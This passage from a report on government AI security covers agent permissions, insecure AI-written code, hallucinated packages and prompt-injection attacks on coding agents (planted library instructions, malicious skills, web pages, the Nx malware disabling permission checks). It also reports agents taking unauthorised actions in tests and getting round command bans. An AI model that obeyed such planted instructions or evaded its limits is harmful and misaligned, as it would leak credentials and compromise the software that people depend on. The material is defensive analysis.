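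These measures work well against theft, but they don't help much when an attacker is steering the agent. The agent can then request a valid token for any action it has the right to take. Software that can approve a payment in a second can also do a lot in five minutes.

Checking each action before the agent takes it gives the organisation another chance to stop the attack. A central service checks which agent is making the request, what action it is requesting and which record it would use. The service could refuse any payment to a bank account that changed in the past week, which would have stopped the procurement fraud. But somebody has to think of that rule in advance, and if the service fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, not what it does there.

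### Recording who asked for what

When an officer gives agent A a task and A passes part of it to agent B, B's token should name all three and give B no more rights than it needs for that part. If R(x) is the set of actions that x may take, B should be able to take only the actions in:

R(officer) ∩ R(A) ∩ R(B)

These are the actions that all three may take. Under the same rule, the patching agent could not have deleted the firewall logs on behalf of the insider, who had no right to delete them.

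The rule would not have stopped the procurement fraud if the officer who set the task could approve payments and edit contracts. Everyone in the recorded chain would then have had the necessary rights, and the false instruction came from the converter, a tool that wasn't in the chain. To prevent the fraud, the organisation could either treat the converter's text as coming from another party and reduce the agent's rights after reading it, as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends, or issue a token for one payment to one named account.

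OAuth can show that one agent is acting for someone else, but this is harder in long chains. NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* notes that identity and accountability can fragment when one agent calls a second, which calls a third. A specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry information about who is acting for whom along the chain and reduce the rights at each step. The Five Eyes agencies also want organisations to record every delegation, give it an expiry time and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. Agents should have no write access to logs, because they could use it to delete records.

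The guidance calls for a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers should decide which actions these are, because an agent that decides for itself could classify a dangerous step as routine. Too many approval requests are also a problem, which NIST compares to a known attack in which a criminal sends login prompts to someone's phone until they tap "allow" to make them stop. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible solution. For example, an officer might approve a plan to convert the price, match the invoice and pay the account on file, and the agent would have to ask again before changing the bank details.

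### The state of NIST's work

Most of these parts already exist, but agencies don't yet have a tested NIST design that shows how to combine them for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed to produce one and asked basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to make its logs tamper-proof. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

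NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens in September. In October it followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The main project is at an early stage. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is a term some US documents now use for AI) still listed it as soliciting comments. The centre had published a summary of the responses and was still deciding what the project should cover.

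The concept paper also limits the first stage to agents inside an organisation, where staff have more control. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, though public bodies already have to deal with them.

A good design won't be enough if agencies' existing systems can't support it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed access control than organisations have put in place. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed more research on agent identity as one of 16 policy options in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

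### How often this happens

Neither the Five Eyes guidance nor NIST's August post counts over-privileged agents or measures how much damage they cause. The procurement fraud is an illustration, so it shows how such an attack could work but not how likely it is.

The closest measurement comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that in 10 of those runs (about 8%), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agents didn't have to escape from their test environment, because it allowed them to do more than the testers intended. The procurement example has the same gap between access and purpose, although an agent trying to solve a hacking challenge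 is more likely to exploit it than one processing invoices.

A real break-in supports NIST's concern about agents finding and using forgotten credentials. Bhushan cites the account by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, of how OpenAI's agents collected credentials and moved between its internal systems. The incident doesn't show how often ordinary office agents would do this.

### Should governments use agents only for low-risk work?

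The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

In GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on information technology and cybersecurity, argued for wider use of agents. If attackers use them, he said, defenders will have to respond at the same speed with the same tools. A security team that waits for a person to read every alert may respond too late. Walsh also said that organisations need to work out what limits to put on these agents.

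The agencies' advice is sensible given how little anyone has measured, but a low-risk task can come with high-risk access. For example, a bot that schedules meetings may be able to read every senior official's calendar. An agency that approves agents based only on their tasks could follow the advice and still be badly exposed. A strict ban could also backfire if staff quietly share their passwords with agents. NIST warns that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

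Walsh's argument is strongest for cyber defence, where a delay of minutes can matter. It doesn't justify letting an agent approve contracts or decide benefit claims, because no attacker forces the agency to do those things at machine speed. Losing control of a defensive agent is also dangerous, and Booth and colleagues note that the agent's need for access to sensitive security data across many connected systems raises the risk.

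An agency can decide which actions an agent may take without approval by looking at what each action does and whether staff can undo it. It could let a defensive agent read logs and disconnect a suspicious laptop for ten minutes, but require a person's approval before the agent deletes accounts or shuts down a benefits system. Even temporary disconnections need limits, since an attacker could use the agent to disconnect a thousand laptops at once.

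GAO's options include requiring a human to authorise consequential security actions initiated by AI, and restricting autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified. The second option depends on a credible way to certify these systems, but GAO reports that there are still no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the defensive or offensive capabilities of generative AI.

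## How AI coding tools put vulnerable code into government software

A coding tool can put a vulnerability into an agency's software even when no attacker is involved. A programmer asks for a feature, the tool writes code that works but contains a flaw, and the flaw stays until somebody finds it. Human programmers make the same mistakes, so the tools are a problem mainly if they make such mistakes more often or produce code faster than people can check it.

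### Why a model writes insecure code

Suppose a developer at a benefits agency asks for a page where staff can look up claims by surname. The tool might write this in Python:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

This code allows SQL injection. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name creates a condition that is true for every row, and the page lists every claim. A parameterised query fixes this:

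```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

A developer who tries the page by searching for "Jones" will get the right answer from either version.

Models learn to program largely from public code, a lot of which is flawed. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Security experts read 120 of the failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol did this too, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a looser one.

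A model also lacks the system's security requirements unless someone supplies them. The benefits agency may have a rule that staff can see only claims from their own region, but someone asking the model for a search page probably won't mention it. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the models did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts both worked and avoided the flaw. Memory safety requires code to check, for instance, that data fits in the space set aside for it, and such checks are much alike from one program to the next. When safe code depended on knowing which information to withhold, fewer than 1% of attempts both worked and avoided the flaw.

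Developers usually judge code by whether it works, and Wu and colleagues suspect that AI models are trained to the same standard. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug that they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the service worked. But it failed all four security tests because it read the files with a default loader that lets the uploader choose which kinds of object the program creates, which can allow an attacker to run code on the server. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed.

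### How often models write secure code in tests

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-relevant tasks. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed it was more secure. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reports that another user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, had similar results, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes the two studies as partly conflicting. Both user studies tested assistants much weaker than today's coding agents.

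Each task in Wu and colleagues' more recent benchmark describes what the software should do and never mentions security. The model has to fill in a function in some tasks and write a whole file or a large part of a project in others. One set of hidden tests checks whether the code works, and another attacks the running program. Five of the six models wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks, but the best of them, Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

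Wu and colleagues then reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working code, no reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

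Adding the reminder to its tools' standing instructions takes almost no effort, so an agency should at least do that. Even with the reminder, every model failed on more than half of the tasks. A general reminder doesn't specify which data to withhold, and results barely improved for flaws that expose such data.

Wu and colleagues favoured hard cases, and every task covers a place where the original code was vulnerable, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Another benchmark, BaxBench, has 392 tasks, each to build a small web application. One model's results, reproduced in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), were much better, with 86% of its applications working and 56% also withstanding every attack. A reminder that named the relevant weaknesses raised the secure share to 69% but lowered the share that worked to 81%.

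### Code in real projects

Laboratory prompts may not reflect how developers use AI coding tools at work, because developers choose which tasks to delegate and usually edit the result. Developers in a British government trial used only 15% of the AI-generated code without edits, according to Government Technology's *Government coders using AI to save time*.

Kraishan compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from five coding agents and from humans on the code-sharing site GitHub. An automated scan found a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests that it could analyse and 4.6% of the humans'. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. The data end in July 2025, so they cover much older models than those Wu and colleagues tested.

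*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that developers had labelled as AI-generated in comments with code of similar size that people had written in the same projects before any AI use was visible. A scanner raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. But many of the alerts were for harmless faults such as unused variables, and the rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at about 0.5 per thousand lines. AI code had more high-risk alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. Files with AI code also needed more changes over the next 90 days.

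Neither study shows that AI-written code is clearly worse than human code once it reaches a real project. But scanners only recognise patterns, so they can flag a database command with user input pasted into it but not code that breaks an unstated rule, such as one that staff in one region shouldn't see claims from another. Models are especially bad at following such rules, so the scans probably miss some of their most serious mistakes.

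Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and traces which ones came from AI-written code. It listed 78 that such code had introduced between May 2025 and late March 2026. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number is five to ten times higher, because many projects strip out the traces of AI use. The rise could simply reflect more AI-written code, and the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how much of that code there is.

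### Packages that don't exist

Most software relies on packages, code that other people publish on registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes names a package that doesn't exist, because it predicts a plausible name instead of looking one up. Attackers can register that name and publish malicious code under it, a technique called slopsquatting.

An attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the names of packages it invents. The attacker then publishes malicious packages under those names, which is free and requires no review by the registry. Months later, a developer at a tax agency asks a similar question, gets one of those names and runs the install command, which downloads the attacker's package from the registry and runs its code on the developer's machine.

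Recent models still invent packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers included at least one invented package, so an agency whose developers asked a thousand such questions could expect 22 to 34 of these answers. In a comparable test of 2024 models, invented packages averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, now invents packages about as rarely as the commercial models, but the best commercial models have hardly improved.

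Small models can invent packages far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 39% of the packages named by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters didn't exist. An agency that runs a small model on its own hardware to keep its code private could take on more of this risk. A coding agent that searches the registry before choosing a package might invent far fewer, but Churilov didn't test any such agents.

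Attackers don't seem to be exploiting most of these names. Somebody registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in one. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed as malware. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' tools.

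Checking that a package exists doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker's package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA recommends agencies formally review and approve open-source tools before adopting them. An agency can enforce this by letting developers install packages only from an internal store of approved ones, so that any attempt to install a package under an invented name fails.

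### Old systems, contractors and too much code to read

Government systems often stay in use for decades, and old flaws in them can spread to new code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed security-critical sections from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write them again. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the proper safety checks and one in which it didn't.

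All five models wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure code 91% of the time in the secure projects and 42% in the insecure ones. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the agents said in 77% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. Telling them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it, and telling them to follow the project's style widened it. An agency that tells its coding tools to follow its house style may therefore be spreading vulnerabilities already in its code.

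The experiment covered only 20 pairs of tasks, and Sun and colleagues had edited the similar code to create more secure and less secure versions. In a separate test, agents wrote web applications alongside unrelated ones. When the unrelated applications were insecure, the share of working, secure code was only 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no other applications. The danger seems greatest when an agent builds on existing code, as it would in most government systems. Fixing known flaws before an agent extends a system would give the agent fewer bad examples to copy.

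AI coding tools can also translate old programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested using AI to rewrite critical components in a memory-safe language, which would rule out many memory errors. But a translated program can lose protections that were never in the original code. For example, a benefits program from the 1980s might not check who is asking for a record because only terminals in a staffed office could reach it. If a faithful translation were put on a public website, it would show the record to anyone.

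Neither Wu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested translation. But in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, models were at least as likely to produce code that was both working and secure when they rebuilt a large part of a project from a description as when they filled in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code may lead a model to recreate the original flaw. If so, rebuilding a component from a written specification could be safer than translating it line by line, although every model wrote working code less often on the larger tasks.

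An agency may not know whether AI wrote a contractor's code. A contract could require the contractor to disclose this, but the agency would have trouble checking. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, a project with more than 300 security advisories that appears to be largely AI-written. Georgia Tech could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories. A requirement for security tests is easier to enforce because it applies regardless of who wrote the code. An agency that checks only whether software works could still accept vulnerable code, since most of the vulnerable code in Wu and colleagues' benchmark passed that check.

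People also have to review all this code. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* describes NCSC research that found the number of defects per line has stayed roughly constant, while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. Together, these imply about 22% more defects each year. An agency would need to find and fix flaws at a similarly growing rate to keep the number from rising.

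Coding agents add to reviewers' workload. Kraishan found that Claude Code's long pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents', and concluded that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. Santos (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that people take longer to review agents' security-related changes and accept fewer of them. That caution is reassuring, but it may not extend to changes that don't look security-related, such as adding a search page.

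Reviewers need skill as well as time. *GenAI and software development* (2025), from Britain's environment department, Defra, says that judging whether generated code is correct and secure takes deep expertise, and that senior developers gain the most from the tools. Many users of the Pentagon's Agent Designer lack that expertise.

### Official guidance and trials

DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* explains that, under British guidance, developers should thoroughly understand any code they produce with an AI assistant and answer for it as if they had written every line. This rule is sound, but it limits how much code each developer can safely accept, so an agency that also expects large time savings is encouraging developers to break it.

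The UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial from November 2024 to February 2025, offering 2,500 AI coding assistant licences across central government and collecting data through surveys and usage records. The main result published in its report, *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), was that assistants saved each developer the equivalent of 28 working days a year. Surveys and usage records can't show whether the resulting software had more or fewer vulnerabilities. To find out, an agency would have to give similar tasks to developers with and without the tools, then attack the code they produced.

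Chismon wrote in March 2026 that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations. Among other safeguards, he called for tools that write secure code by default, AI review of all code, and strict limits on what software can do even after an attacker compromises it. These limits are especially useful because they still work when both the model and the reviewer miss a flaw. For instance, if the database itself shows each employee only the claims from their own region, an injection flaw in the search page can't expose claims from other regions.

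### Whether AI repairs more than it breaks

The same models can look for flaws in an agency's existing code, which may offset some of the harm, but early results were poor. CISA ran a pilot from late 2023 to early 2024 to see whether tools that use AI detect vulnerabilities better than those that don't. It concluded that analysts needed substantial time to learn the AI tools and that the improvement "may be negligible", MeriTalk reported.

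Models have become much better at this since then. In a later British exercise, teams used them to scan the public code of nine government departments and reported 407 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. Some were already known, but others were new, including ways to bypass a login or run code remotely. The departments fixed every critical or high-risk weakness they judged exploitable. This is good evidence that scanning helps, which matters especially because attackers can run similar models on the same code.

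Security fixes written by AI also need checking. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) examined 675 security-related changes by AI agents and found that the changes introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws.

Asking a different model to review the code should catch more flaws, because different models evidently miss different ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 wrote working, secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six models did so for 198. All six failed on the other 252. Review by the same model can also help. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time.

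This evidence does not show whether AI tools introduce more flaws than they help fix. Georgia Tech counts flaws that AI introduced, while the British exercise counted flaws that AI found in different software. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for signs of AI agents in fixes linked to GitHub's security advisories, but it can identify only likely cases because developers decide whether to label a change as AI-written. To measure the net effect, an agency would have to track new and repaired flaws in the same systems for several years.

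Agencies have a stronger case for using AI to scan code than for using it to write more. Scanning adds no vulnerabilities by itself, though staff must have time to act on the findings. New code adds to what staff have to review, so an agency should let AI agents write only as much as its people and security tests can check.

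## How coding agents give attackers a way into software projects

A coding tool can introduce flaws by accident, and an attacker can also take over the tool to reach the software it works on. An agency that has never bought a coding agent may still be exposed, because the companies that write its software may use one.

### Why a coding agent is worth attacking

Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that a coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's account. The keys for putting new code on the live system are often in the same folders as the project.

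The agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as bug reports, documentation and code. Any of it could contain a prompt injection, and because the agent can run commands, it can be running the attacker's code within seconds.

An agency can protect an email agent by removing most of its tools, but a coding agent needs its tools. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) explain in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that a coding agent is useful because it can compile code, read the error message, try a fix and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone. It can also look things up online and install packages. These abilities and the private data on the laptop it runs on form the same combination that made EchoLeak possible.

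By December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in over ten AI coding tools, according to Liu and colleagues.

### From a planted file to a government server

Suppose a contractor maintains a benefits agency's payment software. One of its developers asks a coding agent to try out a free library for reading PDF forms, and an attacker has planted instructions in the library's files. The agent follows them and runs a command that sends the developer's keys to the attacker. The attacker logs in as the developer and adds a few lines to the payment software. The contractor's build system, which turns source code into a finished product, includes those lines in the next monthly release. The agency installs the release because it comes from a trusted supplier.

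This is a software supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises a supplier to reach its customers. The attacker in this example never had to break into the agency's network.

Researchers have found several places where such an attack could start, including the project itself. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) described eight flaws that let a project received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no fix at publication. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disclosed a similar problem in its Q Developer assistant in June. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), opening a malicious project could run commands from its configuration files, but only if the user agreed to trust the project. That condition offers limited protection because a developer who has just downloaded a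 project to use it will probably agree. Checking the files first may not help. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which a clean-looking project put a Claude Code user's credentials at risk.

Attackers can also target coding agents through web pages. In December 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 531 websites with the same text addressed to coding agents. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* describes the text as instructions to copy a project's entire history to an unfamiliar server, disguised as a backup procedure with safety warnings. That history can include passwords deleted from the current version years ago. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

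Developers also add extensions to their agents, including "skills", files of instructions for a particular task. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skills, of which about 96% worked on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. Connected tools, which link an agent to an outside service such as a bug tracker, can be malicious too. The random-facts tool that Invariant Labs used to steal WhatsApp messages was a connected tool.

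An attacker may be able to get malicious code into a project without stealing any keys. In Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), the attacker files a helpful-looking bug report on a public project, and the project's maintainer assigns it to GitHub's Copilot agent. Hidden instructions in the report make Copilot add a backdoor, a secret way in, to its proposed fix. If the maintainer accepts the fix, the backdoor becomes part of the product.

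Some companies run coding agents automatically on their build systems, so a stranger's bug report can reach an agent before any employee reads it. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covered research from August 2026 on agents that the three companies ran in their own GitHub projects. An attacker could use a bug report to take over Claude Code there and steal credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's service. Anthropic issued several patches. Customers could have had the same problem, because the three companies had shipped them similar default settings.

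Even using an agent to look for vulnerabilities has risks. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that required only that a user ask the agent to check a third-party library for flaws. The library contained instructions that made the agent run the attacker's code. Staff should therefore scan unfamiliar code on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

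### The Amazon Q and Nx attacks

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traced the attack to a GitHub token with more access than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public project, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

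AWS found that the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS describes no safeguard that would have blocked the code if it had been valid, so a more careful attacker might have done serious damage. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. It also published a hash of the bad version (a short string calculated from the file's contents) so that customers could find any remaining copies.

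The attack on Nx a month later succeeded. Nx is a popular tool for building software projects, and developers install it from the npm registry. An attacker exploited a flaw in the Nx project's automated GitHub workflow to steal a token for publishing packages. As Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* explains, the attacker then published malicious versions directly to npm without changing the source code on GitHub. Inspecting that source code would therefore not have revealed the attack.

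The malicious versions stole access tokens, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and files of passwords. They also looked for coding agents on the victim's machine, including Claude, Gemini and Q, switched off their permission checks and used them to search for more sensitive files. Researchers quoted in *NPM Ecosystem Suffers Two AI-Enabled Credential Stealing Supply Chain Attacks* said this worked in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' safeguards sometimes intervened. The researchers saw over a thousand valid GitHub tokens and about twenty thousand other files among the stolen data.

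The malicious versions were available for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025). In October 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* reported that the attack was one of three that together compromised more than 500 npm packages.

The Nx attacker had already run a program on each victim's machine before using the coding agents there, so the agents did not provide the initial access. They saved the attacker the work of writing a good search program. The rest of the malware could steal tokens and keys without them, so it isn't clear how much the agents added to the damage.

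### A flaw in four coding agents

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The flaw undermined a safeguard for plugins, which are packaged extensions. Plugin marketplaces "pin" each plugin to a reviewed version so that its owner can't later replace it with something harmful.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's project could supply different code, and the agent would report a normal installation. The victim did not have to click on anything. Tokens like those stolen in the Nx attack could give an attacker the control this requires.

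The fix is one line of code that compares what the agent received with what it requested. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not, and Google said it would never fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* warns that marketplaces can't fix the flaw themselves, so users have to update their agents. An agency that allowed only reviewed plugins would still have been vulnerable until it updated its agents, and one that keeps using Gemini CLI will stay vulnerable.

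### Adversa's test of Copilot CLI

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI showed that a single web page could make Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's agent, give away a developer's secrets. The agent was in autopilot mode, which lets it act without asking permission. The page contained scrambled instructions, which safety filters couldn't read, and the means to unscramble them. The agent unscrambled them and treated the result as its own plan. The contents of a file of production passwords reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, Heaton reports, and nothing on the screen showed that they had left.

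One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Copilot can also choose the model automatically, and Adversa says the user then "does not choose, and does not see" which one is running. An agency could therefore test the product with a model that refuses and later get the one that carried out the attack. It should select a model it has tested and switch off automatic selection.

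GitHub declined to class the attack as a vulnerability, citing the user's own choices. Microsoft had made a similar argument a year earlier about a malicious file name that could manipulate Copilot Chat. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft replied that the user had added the malicious file, so the behaviour fitted the intended design of "workspace trust", a setting that lets users mark a project as safe.

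This argument has some merit, because a developer who turns on autopilot gives up the chance to stop a bad command. But that developer agreed only to let the agent work without interruption, which is different from agreeing to let it send passwords to a stranger, and could not see the instructions or perhaps even the model. Companies also draw this line in different places. AWS issued a security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), when a researcher showed that planted text could make its coding tools run certain commands without confirmation.

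The classification matters because security teams rely on lists of published vulnerabilities to decide what to fix. If the supplier doesn't classify a problem as a vulnerability, it may never appear on those lists, and the supplier may not patch it. An agency would then have to learn of the problem some other way and disable autopilot itself.

### Google's warning and the evidence on governments

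On 8 September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group warned that AI coding tools had become a primary target for attackers. Much of its evidence concerns a criminal group it calls UNC6780, which has compromised packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, reports that the group's malware takes tokens from the memory of build machines and uses them to publish packages that pass automated trust checks. The malware also hides files in the folders that coding assistants keep inside a project, where they don't stand out. The group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

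Google also said that faster development with AI has probably led people to examine outside packages less closely. This is an inference, while its account of UNC6780 is based on observed attacks. Google expects other attackers to imitate UNC6780 because the group's malware is now openly available.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a government victim in any of these cases. The Nx attack is the most likely to have had one, because it may have exposed so many developers, some of whom could have worked for agencies or their contractors. The tampered Amazon Q extension may have reached government machines, but its malicious code couldn't run. AIR, Adversa and Trail of Bits each demonstrated possible attacks rather than documenting real ones against agencies.

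Google reported that attackers looking for proprietary AI models and research had targeted government and military organisations. For example, a Chinese state group it calls UNC6508 has targeted military research institutions in North America. However, Coker's report doesn't connect these attacks to coding tools.

The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring. A thief can use a contractor's stolen key months later, and investigators may not be able to trace the break-in to a coding agent.

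### Which defence blocks which step

A coding tool can ask the developer to approve each command, but Vyskočil and colleagues expect most people to give up and choose "allow all". Agents can get around lists of forbidden commands. Some that were banned from using Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, have reportedly done the same thing through a Python script.

**Isolation** keeps an attacker who controls the agent away from the rest of the laptop. The agent runs in a container or virtual machine, a closed-off environment that holds only the files for its task. In the example of the benefits contractor, the agent would still follow the planted instructions, but it couldn't reach the developer's keys. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source system that isolates agents this way and treats both the agent and the code it writes as untrusted. The protection depends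 on the container having no flaws, and the agent can still damage the project it is working on.

**Restricted network access** makes it harder to send stolen data out. If the agent had been able to contact only its model provider and an internal store of packages, the passwords in Adversa's test could not have reached the attacker's server. But the Nx malware uploaded what it stole to GitHub, so a list of permitted sites that included all of GitHub would not have stopped it. The list has to limit GitHub access to the agency's own projects.

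**Separate credentials** limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. An agent might have a short-lived key that lets it propose changes to one project but not accept them or publish a release. A key with narrower permissions would probably have prevented the Amazon Q attack. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't even hold the key to its own AI service, because a prompt injection could make the agent reveal it. A program outside the agent's container could add the key to each request instead.

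An agency can block any extension, skill or connected tool that its staff haven't reviewed. This would stop most malicious skills, but it might not stop attacks like the Amazon Q release, which came from the official supplier, or the plugin flaw, which let attackers replace reviewed code. Waiting a few days before installing new versions also helps, since the malicious Nx packages were removed within hours. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

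**Software inventories** help agencies respond faster to an attack, though they don't block any step of it. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so an agency can quickly check whether it uses a compromised one. The Amazon Q extension would not appear on such a list, because it is a tool on the developer's machine rather than part of the product. Nx might be missing for the same reason, so an inventory should also cover developers' tools.

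**Signed builds** protect the last step, when the agency installs the software. The supplier's build system signs each release with a private key and records which source code it used. The agency checks the signature and the record before installing. This should catch a release published from outside the build system, as in the Nx attack. It would not have caught the tampered Amazon Q extension, because the malicious code was in the official source and a signature only shows where a release came from. UNC6780's method could also defeat it, because the group takes its tokens from the build machine.

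None of these measures would catch a backdoor like the one in Trail of Bits' demonstration, where the agent only does its normal job of proposing a change. Catching it takes a careful reviewer, preferably someone other than the person who gave the agent the task.

An agency can enforce all of these measures on its own machines, but it can't see how a contractor's developers set up their laptops. It could write the requirements into the contract and ask for evidence of compliance. It can check the signatures and the component list itself each time a release arrives.

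## What governments risk by depending on a model supplier

Agencies can check the signature on a software release, but a signature can't show them how an AI model will behave. Most agencies don't have a copy of the model they use, because it runs on another organisation's computers. They depend on the model's supplier to protect their data, deliver a model that nobody has tampered with, and keep it available.

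### What leaves the agency

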